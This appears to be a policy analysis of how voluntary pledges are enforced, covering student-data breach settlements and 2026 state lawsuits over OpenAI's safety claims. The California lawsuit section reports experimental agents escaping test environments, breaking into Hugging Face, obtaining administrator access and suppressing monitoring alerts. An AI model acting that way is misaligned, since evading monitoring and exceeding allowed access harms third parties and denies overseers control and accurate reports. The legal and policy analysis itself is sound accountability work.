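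Neither outlet reported that the College Board, Illuminate or PowerSchool had given FPF money, so funding doesn't easily explain why FPF treated them differently. Still, a sponsor that relies on an industry's goodwill has reasons to avoid public fights with companies in that industry, even if no donor asks for a favour.

The FTC approves private organisations that police compliance with COPPA, the US children's online privacy law, and gives favourable treatment to companies that join their programmes. It removed one of these organisations, Aristotle International, from its approved list, and the FTC's head of consumer protection cited a "clear conflict of interest" in how such organisations are funded. FPF did not need FTC approval to run the Pledge, so the FTC had no approval to withdraw if FPF was too lenient.

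### Who could remove an AI company

The AI commitments have no equivalent of FPF. The administration that secured the White House commitments left office in January 2025. Either government behind the Seoul commitments could presumably disown a company, but it would first have to show that the company had broken its promise, and the companies set their own risk thresholds.

A missed deadline is easier to establish, but METR still counted the eight companies without a safety framework in March 2025 as Seoul signatories. FPF's argument against removal is also stronger here than for student data. A company that leaves the Seoul list is no longer promising those governments to hold back a model it cannot make safe, and nobody can remove a company from its own safety framework.

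Critics of AI companies have publicly rebuked them instead. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI systems that build better AI, while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

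The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, along with people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them a "rare coalition". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists more specific charges, including that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

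A company that openly weakens its own promise has not necessarily broken it, so a sponsor checking compliance might find no reason to remove the company. Critics can still issue a rebuke like this one, and they don't need the company's cooperation or anyone's permission to do so.

The statement on Anthropic is less careful, however. FPF quoted the clauses it thought Illuminate had violated and asked a question that the company could have answered. The statement gives a general verdict and sets no condition under which its signatories would withdraw it. METR, which had seen internal evidence, had agreed a month earlier that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, though it called the company's case for this inadequate. Some signatories also founded or run other AI companies, and a rival could gain from damage to Anthropic's reputation, whereas FPF's funders had reason to prefer leniency.

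*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The share sale went ahead as planned and raised a record sum of over $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* had reported a possible valuation of $2 trillion earlier, when New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause the sale until it resolved safety concerns. The lower valuation can't be attributed to the critics, because share prices depend on too many other things. The statement may have more effect on recruits or legislators, but that would take longer to see.

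Regular grades give a company more reason to improve, because it can do better next time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. Mistral objected to the standard itself, telling Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers build in the safety controls they need.

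Mistral had never agreed to the index's criteria, so it could dispute them without breaking a commitment. But it had agreed to the Seoul deadline for a safety framework and missed it. A sponsor using FPF's procedure could have asked Mistral for the framework, given it 30 days to respond, and published either its reply or a notice that it had not replied.

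## Legal action against student data companies that broke promises

When FPF referred Illuminate to the authorities in August 2022, no regulator had enforced the Pledge, according to The 74. Mississippi's attorney general had invoked the Pledge in the 2017 lawsuit against Google, but apparently won no order or payment over it.

The FTC, California and New York have since acted against Illuminate, and Texas has sued PowerSchool. New York came closest to enforcing the Pledge. Its officials quoted the Pledge in their findings and concluded that Illuminate had violated the state's deceptive practices law. California and Texas mentioned the Pledge among the companies' statements about security, and the FTC did not mention it. None of the four brought a charge specifically for breaking the Pledge.

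### What a regulator has to show

The FTC has used the same basic test for deception since 1983. It must show that a company made a statement or left out information in a way that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices or behavior. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

When Illuminate signed the pledge in 2016, for example, it publicly promised to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme. Schools and parents could reasonably take this to mean that Illuminate had such a programme. If it didn't, the signature misled them. There is evidence that the statement was material in Illuminate's own blog post, quoted in the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state's settlement with the company. Illuminate wrote that news of its signature would "give parents and educators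 confidence that data privacy safeguards are in place".

FPF based its claim that the Pledge was legally enforceable on this argument. The difficult part is usually showing that the statement was false. To prove that a security programme was unreasonable, a regulator has to investigate what the company did, and that investigation may also produce evidence for other charges that don't depend on the Pledge.

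Promises about future conduct are harder still to enforce, because a company may make a promise sincerely and later change its mind. Breaking the promise does not prove that the company lied. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* against PowerSchool dealt with this problem by challenging a statement about what the company was doing at the time. After a White House event on school cybersecurity in 2023, PowerSchool said it would publish a plan for building security into its products, and two years later it had not. Texas alleged that PowerSchool had falsely represented that it was drafting the plan.

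Deception can be easier to prove under state law than under the FTC's standard. Under Texas law, a statement is deceptive if it could deceive "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person". A company that relies on definitions in the Pledge's small print would have a weaker defence there, because a credulous person is unlikely to read them.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company made no promise. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

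### How Illuminate lost the data

In late December 2021, attackers tried five stolen sets of access keys on Illuminate's Amazon cloud account. The fifth belonged to a former employee with administrator privileges. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the employee had left in April 2018, so the keys had remained active for more than three and a half years. Three of the five sets had at some point been in source code that Illuminate stored online, according to the New York Attorney General, but Illuminate never established how the attackers obtained the keys.

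An Amazon security tool recorded 44 suspicious events during the attack, but nobody at Illuminate reviewed them. The attackers copied 787 database backups, which held unencrypted records on 10.1 million students, and on 8 January 2022 they began deleting Illuminate's files. Illuminate's staff discovered the intrusion only after several of the company's websites went down.

Illuminate had known about some of the weaknesses for almost two years. In January 2020, an outside security firm gave its network a C and warned about poor control of user accounts. The firm found the same problem in February 2021. The FTC also learned that Illuminate had no policy for deleting old data until March 2022. The stolen records included data from a New York district that had been a customer about a decade earlier, and from an Illinois district that never put the product into use.

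The authorities could learn all this because a regulator can require a company to hand over security assessments and internal records. But the authorities investigated only after the data was gone.

Illuminate was also slow to tell schools about the breach. Some of its contracts promised notice within 24 or 48 hours of discovering a breach, but it notified most schools between March and July 2022. Its new owner, Renaissance Learning, later found that Illuminate's first analysis had missed many records. In October 2023, the company identified nearly 387,000 more students. New York's total of affected students rose from about 1.1 million to 1.7 million.

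### What the FTC charged

The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated conduct, on 1 December 2025. The complaint had three counts:

- Illuminate's security practices were unfair because they exposed students to harm that it could have prevented at relatively low cost.
- Illuminate deceived schools and families by saying that it took reasonable measures to protect students' information.
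- Illuminate deceived school districts by promising prompt notice of a breach.

The FTC based its deception counts on Illuminate's privacy policy and its contracts with schools in New York, Connecticut and Colorado. The policy included the sentence "We pledge our unwavering commitment to student data privacy", but that was Illuminate's own wording and had no stated connection to the Student Privacy Pledge. When the FTC's head of consumer protection said that Illuminate had "pledged" to protect children's information, he was also describing the company's own claims.

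The contracts gave the FTC stronger evidence than the Pledge could have. In 2020 Illuminate promised two New York education authorities that it would encrypt student data in its custody, but it stored the data in plain text. This broke the promise regardless of what counted as a "reasonably designed" programme.

But vague wording can't fully explain why the FTC ignored the Pledge, because the FTC also quoted an even vaguer claim from Illuminate's privacy policy, to "protect your data like it's our own". The FTC may not have needed another statement, since it could have brought all three counts even if Illuminate had never signed the Pledge.

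### How the states used the Pledge

New York, California and Connecticut announced their settlements on 6 November 2025, almost four weeks before the FTC. New York's findings cover the Pledge in the most detail. They quote the commitment to a comprehensive security programme, Illuminate's blog post about signing, and the promise added in 2020 to "comply with applicable laws". They then list similar promises in contracts and describe how Illuminate failed to protect the data despite all these promises.

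The New York Attorney General and the state education department concluded that Illuminate had violated Education Law 2-d, the state's student privacy statute, and section 349 of the General Business Law, which prohibits deceptive practices. The findings quote Illuminate's contractual promises, but the only public statements by the company that they quote are the Pledge and the blog post, so the conclusion on deception seems to rest at least partly on the Pledge.

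That supports FPF's legal theory, but it is not a court ruling. The officials did not specify which statements were deceptive, and Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the findings. The evidence about contracts and encryption alone would probably have been enough for a settlement.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes the Pledge among Illuminate's public claims, quotes its security commitment, and notes that FPF dropped the company after the breach. The false advertising count covers Illuminate's "statements regarding its security measures", which could include the Pledge, but no count mentions it by name.

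Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the attorneys general said Illuminate misrepresented its compliance with the Pledge after FPF had removed the company. Neither California's complaint nor New York's findings contain that allegation. They state that Illuminate signed the Pledge, that it had poor security and that FPF removed it. A claim of compliance made after the removal would have been a separate false statement that was easier to prove.

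California also relied on its medical confidentiality law. Schools had used Illuminate's software to record information about disabilities, such as a code for a traumatic brain injury, so the state argued that the law treated Illuminate as a health care provider. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) calls this a novel use of the statute. It also reports that the settlements were the first enforcement of California's and Connecticut's student privacy laws.

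California passed its binding student data law, then known as SOPIPA, in 2014 but took about 11 years to bring its first case under it. Authorities were slow to pursue student data cases under any legal theory, so the Pledge's poor enforcement record may not be due entirely to its being voluntary.

### What Illuminate paid, and how long it took

Illuminate agreed to pay the three states $5.1 million. The amounts come from the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025):

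| State | Students affected | Payment | Payment per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | $1.08 |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.00 |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | $5.24 |

Regulatory Oversight reports that the states divided the money in proportion to the number of affected students, but Connecticut received about five times as much per student as the others. California's student count is also uncertain. The press release that gives it as 3 million also quotes the state's attorney general as referring to "more than 434,000 California students", without explaining the difference. With 434,000 students, California's payment would be about $7.50 per student.

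The FTC's settlement with Illuminate included no payment. One member of the public objected during the comment period, and the FTC replied that it has no authority to seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek them only if Illuminate violates the order, up to $51,744 per violation. The Mondaq commentary *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* calls the settlement a "light-touch remedy".

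The states' settlements come to about 50 cents for each of the 10.1 million students. Illuminate also agreed to pay the attackers an undisclosed amount for the stolen data. The attackers did not return all of it, and Illuminate could not confirm that they had deleted their copies.

The FTC finalised its order on 5 June 2026, almost four years and five months after Illuminate discovered the breach. A pupil in eighth grade at the time of the breach would have been finishing high school. Renaissance had bought Illuminate in April 2022, so the order mostly binds a company under different ownership. The order still protects pupils whose data Illuminate holds, but it does less to deter managers who can sell a company before regulators act against it.

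### What the settlements require

New York's settlement requires a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect student data, almost the same wording as the Pledge, but it also sets deadlines and requires checks. Illuminate must deal with critical and high-risk security flaws within 30 days of detecting them. It must obtain an independent audit within a year and another in each of the next three years. New contracts it drafts must generally provide for deletion of student data within 90 days of the contract's end, with extra time for backups and some other exceptions.

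The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Illuminate to use encryption and multi-factor authentication, and to get an outside assessment every two years for ten years. An FTC official must approve the assessor, who may not base a finding mainly on assurances from Illuminate's management. The assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC as confidential or as trade secrets. FPF's review of a company's written policies included nothing comparable.

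The FTC made the order stricter after the public comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had objected that Illuminate could keep data for any purpose "in connection with" its services, a phrase EPIC thought could cover advertising and other secondary uses. Under the final order, Illuminate must delete information that is not reasonably necessary to provide its contracted services, and may not collect more than it needs for them. It must also publish a retention schedule that gives its reasons for keeping data and a deadline for deleting it.

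EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) welcomed these changes. EPIC had also wanted to stop school contracts from overriding the deletion rules, but the FTC kept an exception for schools that ask Illuminate to retain data, arguing that schools need some flexibility in their daily work. This is a reasonable concern, since a district may need old academic records, but a badly written contract could still allow Illuminate to keep data for longer than pupils would want.

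The order exempts de-identified information, as the Pledge does, but only the order defines the term. Illuminate may use the exemption only if the data can't reasonably identify a person and the company has both technical safeguards against re-identification and rules that stop buyers and other recipients from attempting it.

### Edmodo and PowerSchool

In its 2023 case against Edmodo, one of the Pledge's first signatories, the FTC relied on COPPA and its own power over unfair practices. The agency alleged that Edmodo had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and used it for advertising. It also accused Edmodo of keeping children's data longer than necessary and of unfairly leaving schools to handle parental consent without giving them the information they needed.

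The Pledge also limited retention and the use of data beyond school purposes, so some of this conduct may have broken Edmodo's promises. But the FTC did not bring a deception count over the Pledge. COPPA offered the FTC a more direct route because the rule sets specific duties and allows civil penalties for a first violation. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo could not pay. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States.

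Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, as Click2Houston's *Texas sues PowerSchool over breach compromising info of over 880,000 students, teachers* (2025) reported. An attacker had used a contractor's login to copy records from PowerSchool's systems in December 2024. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* put the number affected nationwide at 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers.

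Four of the suit's five counts allege deceptive practices, and the fifth alleges that PowerSchool violated the state's identity theft law by failing to protect sensitive information. The Texas Attorney General lists PowerSchool's signing of the Pledge among the statements about security that it calls misleading, alongside the company's privacy policy, contracts and claim to use "state-of-the-art" protections. To show that these claims mattered, Texas quotes PowerSchool's advice that schools examine vendors' security and choose companies "such as PowerSchool".

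Texas also accuses PowerSchool of making a new false statement after the breach. PowerSchool paid a ransom and told schools that the attackers had deleted the data, relying on a video from the attackers. The Dallas school district repeated the assurance to families. In May 2025, criminals used data matching the stolen data to threaten schools in other states.

The possible penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Under the identity theft law, each violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $50,000. Texas argues that PowerSchool committed one violation for each of the 881,249 Texans affected, which would make the minimum about $1.76 billion. That is nearly a third of the $5.6 billion the investment firm Bain Capital paid for the company in 2024. Texas alternatively proposes counting the 1,242 affected schools, which would reduce the minimum to about $2.5 million.

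The deception counts carry a separate penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A company that made no public promises would avoid those counts but could still face penalties under the identity theft law. That law therefore gives a careless company a reason to improve its security even if it never signs a pledge.

### When regulators charged false claims about industry programmes

In 2012, before the Pledge existed, the FTC charged Google with falsely claiming to follow the industry code of the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members had to disclose how they collected and used data. The FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would block Google's advertising cookies, then bypassed those settings. Two other counts concerned Google's own statements about tracking and targeted advertising.

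Google paid $22.5 million to settle the case, without admitting liability. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was under an order from an earlier case about its social network Buzz. That order expressly prohibited Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes, including those run by private bodies, so Google had broken a binding order as well as an industry code.

Illuminate had no such order against it when it made its promises, so the FTC could not seek a penalty for them. The new order forbids Illuminate from misrepresenting "in any manner" how far it protects students' data, though it does not expressly mention membership of privacy programmes. A false pledge about security could violate that ban and expose the company to penalties.

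The FTC's case against Miniclip, a Swiss maker of online games, was simpler. Miniclip had belonged to an FTC-approved COPPA safe harbor programme until the organisation that ran it ended the company's membership in 2015, but Miniclip continued to say it was a member until 2019. In 2020 Miniclip agreed to an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its participation in privacy programmes, but it paid no penalty.

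The FTC needed only to show when Miniclip's membership ended and that the company still claimed to be a member afterwards. It did not have to examine how Miniclip handled children's data, as it would have for a broken security promise like Illuminate's.

The Miniclip case shows that regulators can enforce honesty about membership with few resources. That does little for pupils if the programme is weak, because a member can truthfully display the programme's logo while mishandling their data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, raised this concern about the safe harbor programmes when the agency announced the settlement. The Hill reported that he called on the FTC to "revamp its approach to these third-party privacy policing programs".

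PowerSchool may have given Texas grounds for a similar claim. In a 2023 blog post, the company advertised that it had signed the Pledge, and the Texas Attorney General's lawyers recorded visiting the post on 21 August 2025. By then FPF had removed PowerSchool as a signatory and retired the Pledge. Texas law prohibits a company from claiming an affiliation it does not have, and one of the state's counts relies on that provision. But the petition doesn't mention the removal. PowerSchool could also reply that it had signed the Pledge, so Texas would have to show that readers were likely to think the company was still a signatory.

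## Lawsuits over AI companies' safety promises

State laws against deceptive business practices, which New York and Texas used against school software companies, also apply to companies that build AI models. In 2026, ten states sued OpenAI, all at least partly over what the company had told people about safety. Florida sued in June, eight more states in October, and California in November.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

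On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County. Four of the complaint's ten counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

In the deception count, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, falsely claimed to test it adequately, and did not warn of its dangers. Elsewhere in the complaint, it quotes statements including "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and a line from OpenAI's website calling safety "core to our mission". To show that these statements were false, Florida describes users who killed themselves or other people after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI spent one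 week evaluating GPT-4o's safety instead of the months needed, in order to release the model a day before a rival Google product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

Florida cites two of OpenAI's public commitments. The first is Altman's pledge to give 20% of the company's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people. Florida says the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest chips. The second is OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which Florida describes as requiring extensive expert evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. Florida doesn't say whether OpenAI had classed GPT-4o as high-risk, so the requirement may not have applied.

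Neither commitment appears in any of the ten counts. California treated the Student Privacy Pledge in much the same way in its case against Illuminate, as further evidence that the company's actions contradicted its statements.

Florida wants a jury trial, damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Suing Altman personally could make the case a stronger deterrent. Illuminate's owners sold their company before regulators acted, but a chief executive can't escape a personal judgment by selling the company.

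OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the day of the filing, Fortune (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General's office said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that state prosecutors were conducting a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

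The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* called it an open question whether the state's legal theories would survive in court, since product liability law developed for physical goods. That doubt applies much more to the design and warning counts than to the deception count, because a deception claim works the same way for software as for physical goods.

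Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general as saying that OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Levy (2026) noted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Meta's settlement is thousands of times what Illuminate paid, so OpenAI has reason to fear a much larger loss.

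### California's suit over testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over its research and what it had told people about that research. In July, experimental OpenAI models had reached the public internet during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

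The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, closed environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the break-in, ignored or missed signs that its models had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. It also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

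The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or threatens a whole community, such as a river poisoned by a factory. A state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove the nuisance, a remedy called abatement.

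The title page and opening paragraphs of California's complaint do not cite SB 53, the state's law on AI safety frameworks. The state could still use SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. But SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which Fortune describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the state would probably have to connect the testing failures to a requirement in OpenAI's published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law alone, it only has to show that OpenAI misled people about its testing.

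The opening paragraphs also paraphrase OpenAI's assurances without attributing them to a particular document. They mention neither the Preparedness Framework nor the promises OpenAI made in Seoul.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that he is asking for the return of money that people and organisations lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

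OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent report, and had strengthened its safeguards. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

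The California case was less than three weeks old in early December, so these remain allegations. Florida's case is older, but Smalley reported no ruling when she mentioned it in November.

### Promises, forecasts and aspirations

Some kinds of safety statements are harder to prove deceptive than others. Courts usually excuse vague boasts, known as puffery, because no reasonable buyer takes them as fact. The table sorts five statements from the two complaints by kind.

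| Statement | Kind | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Aspiration | Very little, unless a court reads it as a claim about how the company works |
| AI will bring "astounding triumphs" (Altman, 2024) | Forecast | Proof that he didn't believe it or had no basis for it |
| 20% of computing power will go to a safety team | Promise | Proof that OpenAI never meant to keep it, or later said it was keeping it |
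| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Claim about the product | Proof that the default settings give teenagers little protection |
| OpenAI tests its models in secure, monitored environments | Claim about current practice | Proof that testing was insecure or unmonitored at the time |

The 20% pledge looks like the easiest to disprove because it contains a number. If Florida is right, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it promised. But OpenAI may have made the promise sincerely and later decided that it needed the chips for something else. Florida's complaint also doesn't quote the pledge's exact words, so OpenAI could dispute what the 20% referred to and when it was due.

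Claims about current practice are the best target for a lawsuit because logs and emails can show whether, for example, staff were watching a test in June. The Hugging Face break-in alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's claims were false, just as the data thefts alone didn't prove that school software companies' claims were. Even 80 losses of control are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. In a million tests, the failure rate would be 0.008%, which might be consistent with a secure environment, though perhaps not with a safe one. The allegation that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks is more damaging because it directly contradicts the claim of constant oversight.

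By this standard, the most important promises in the safety frameworks are a weak basis for a deception claim. The Seoul undertaking to hold back an unsafe model, for instance, concerns future conduct. But a state can check a company's statement about its past conduct, such as "we followed our framework before releasing this model." *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers a dispute of this kind, in which the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own framework.

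### Whether safety statements matter to buyers

Florida's case is fairly strong on this point. OpenAI aimed its statement about teenagers at parents, and a parent choosing a chatbot for a 14-year-old would care whether it was true. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim matters to buyers, and Florida's courts use a test for deception much like the FTC's. The state doesn't have to find a parent who read the statement and subscribed because of it. Its separate fraud count is harder to prove, and there Florida alleges that consumers did rely on OpenAI's assurances.

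California will find this harder. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with homework or spreadsheets gets the same product whether or not OpenAI's unreleased models are well contained. Many customers may never have seen a statement about test environments. The people who read such statements closely are mostly researchers, officials, journalists and job applicants, and few of them are acting as consumers when they do. (Investors read them too, but a claim that a company misled its investors belongs to securities law.)

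California could show that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring mattered to a purchase if a business customer chose the company partly because of them. The state alleges that experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. A hospital or law firm that sends confidential files to OpenAI would want to know that. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't say that customers' data was exposed, so California may need more evidence on this point.

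### Harm to people who never bought anything

In a deception case, the harmed person has normally believed a false statement and bought something because of it. Injuries to bystanders don't fit that pattern. Hugging Face's loss did not depend on anyone believing OpenAI, because its servers would have been just as vulnerable if OpenAI had said nothing about test environments. The injuries of the people shot at Florida State University, who may never have used ChatGPT, did not depend on anyone believing OpenAI either.

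The mismatch affects how much a company has to pay. Suppose 100,000 Californians each pay $200 for a year's subscription because of a false statement about secure testing, and a model then escapes and does $1 billion of damage to hospitals that aren't customers. Refunding every subscriber would cost the company $20 million, no matter how much damage the model did. Penalties aren't based on the amount of damage either. At $2,500 per violation, the company would owe $250 million if the court counted each subscriber as a violation, but only $25,000 if it counted ten misleading statements.

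This is probably one reason both states added public nuisance claims, which don't require a false statement or a customer. Bonta stresses in his complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. Florida likewise describes harms that "innocent bystanders" can't avoid. A nuisance claim also suits the remedy California wants most, since a court can order a company to change how it tests models without first working out what each customer lost.

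Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and declined to extend the doctrine to the sale of a lawful product. California's claim against OpenAI has an advantage because it concerns what the company did on its own computers, which makes it closer to the traditional cases about factories and explosives than a claim about a product in customers' hands would be.

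If the nuisance claim succeeds, OpenAI's safety promises will matter much less to the outcome, because a company that had promised nothing would be liable on the same facts. The promises might still help to show that OpenAI knew about the danger.

### What the FTC has done

The Student Privacy Pledge's sponsors expected the FTC to be its main enforcer, but the states have led in enforcing AI companies' safety statements. Boone, Smalley and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) all mention other government lawsuits against OpenAI, none of them filed by the FTC.

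The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product can do. In 2024 the agency settled with Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools and other buyers, over claims about how reliably the scanners found weapons. A school could test that safety claim by carrying a knife through the scanner, but customers have no way to test whether an AI company monitors its experiments.

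The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It issued those orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. The Rytr case concerned fake product reviews, so it has little direct bearing on safety promises, but the cancellation suggests that the agency is reluctant to extend its powers over AI companies.

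### Whether liability makes companies say less

If states sue AI companies over their safety statements, the companies' lawyers may advise them to make fewer, because a company that never describes its safety practices can't misdescribe them. The public would then know less, and outside researchers such as Wang and colleagues would lose much of their evidence.

The two complaints give this objection some support. Florida cites a sentence from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. California cites OpenAI's October 2026 report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research paper on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI disclosed all of this voluntarily. Suppose two labs each lose control of a model ten times, and only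 one publishes the incidents. A state that learns of incidents from publications can sue only the lab that published them, so Pusateri has some grounds for objecting to being singled out.

The lawsuits discourage some kinds of statements more than others. In both cases, the reassurances are the alleged deception, and the admissions are evidence that those reassurances were false. A lab that had said from the start "our test environments sometimes fail, and we don't watch every run" would have given California little to call misleading. If liability leads companies to drop safety claims they can't support, the public loses nothing of value. The danger is that companies will stop publishing bad news because it can show that their earlier reassurances were false.

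Silence has drawbacks for a company too. Hugging Face knew about the July break-in before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Business customers also ask about security before they buy. California sued after months of investigation, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors the same day. Altman had already promised outside access in September, so the announcement may reveal little about how OpenAI will respond to the suit, but the investigation evidently had not led the company to refuse outside access.

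In federal and California courts, a plaintiff generally can't prove that a company was negligent by showing that it fixed a hazard after an accident, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. Judges have generally not extended this protection to reports about what went wrong. A legislature could extend it to AI incident reports, but states would then lose some of their best evidence against companies that had lied.

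Mandatory disclosure more directly prevents companies from avoiding liability by publishing nothing. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether it follows it. This works well for the documents the law requires, but it doesn't cover voluntary research papers on a model's failures, which a company worried about liability can still decide not to publish.

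It also leaves companies a lot of freedom over wording. A company could meet a general duty to describe its testing with a sentence as vague as the Paris Call's clause on outside testing, and a state would struggle to prove that sentence false. To prevent this, a law would have to specify some of the facts a company must report, such as how many times a model got out of its test environment.

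## Changing, leaving and ending a pledge

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can withdraw it instead of breaking it. The earlier model omitted this option and compared only the cost of keeping a promise, *c*, with the expected cost of breaking it, *p* × *L*. If withdrawing costs the company an amount *E*, mostly in criticism and lost customers, then a company that considers only money keeps the promise when *c* exceeds neither *p* × *L* nor *E*.

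The reading-software company in the earlier example could earn $2 million from targeted advertising. A 10% chance of losing $20 million was just enough to make keeping its promise worthwhile. But if it can announce that it has left the pledge, lose $300,000 in school contracts, and start selling the advertising the next day, it will leave. Larger fines and better detection make no difference, because they only affect companies that are still in a pledge.

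### Who signed again after 2020

In 2019 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) opened the Pledge's text for public comment until 15 September. According to its *FPF Announces Pledge 2020 Initiative* (2019), FPF would then move signatories to the new version, and it expected the move to take until 2021. The new text had 14 commitments instead of 12, and the additions, on privacy resources and product design, were vague.

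The 2020 revision of the pledge weakened its rule on changing privacy policies. The 2014 text required companies to give notice before making material changes to their "consumer privacy policies". The 2020 text replaced that term in this rule with "education privacy policies", which it did not define, although it still defined the old term. Ferrari pointed out that Google's privacy notice for schools refers readers to its general policies, and asked whether Google could now change those without telling schools.

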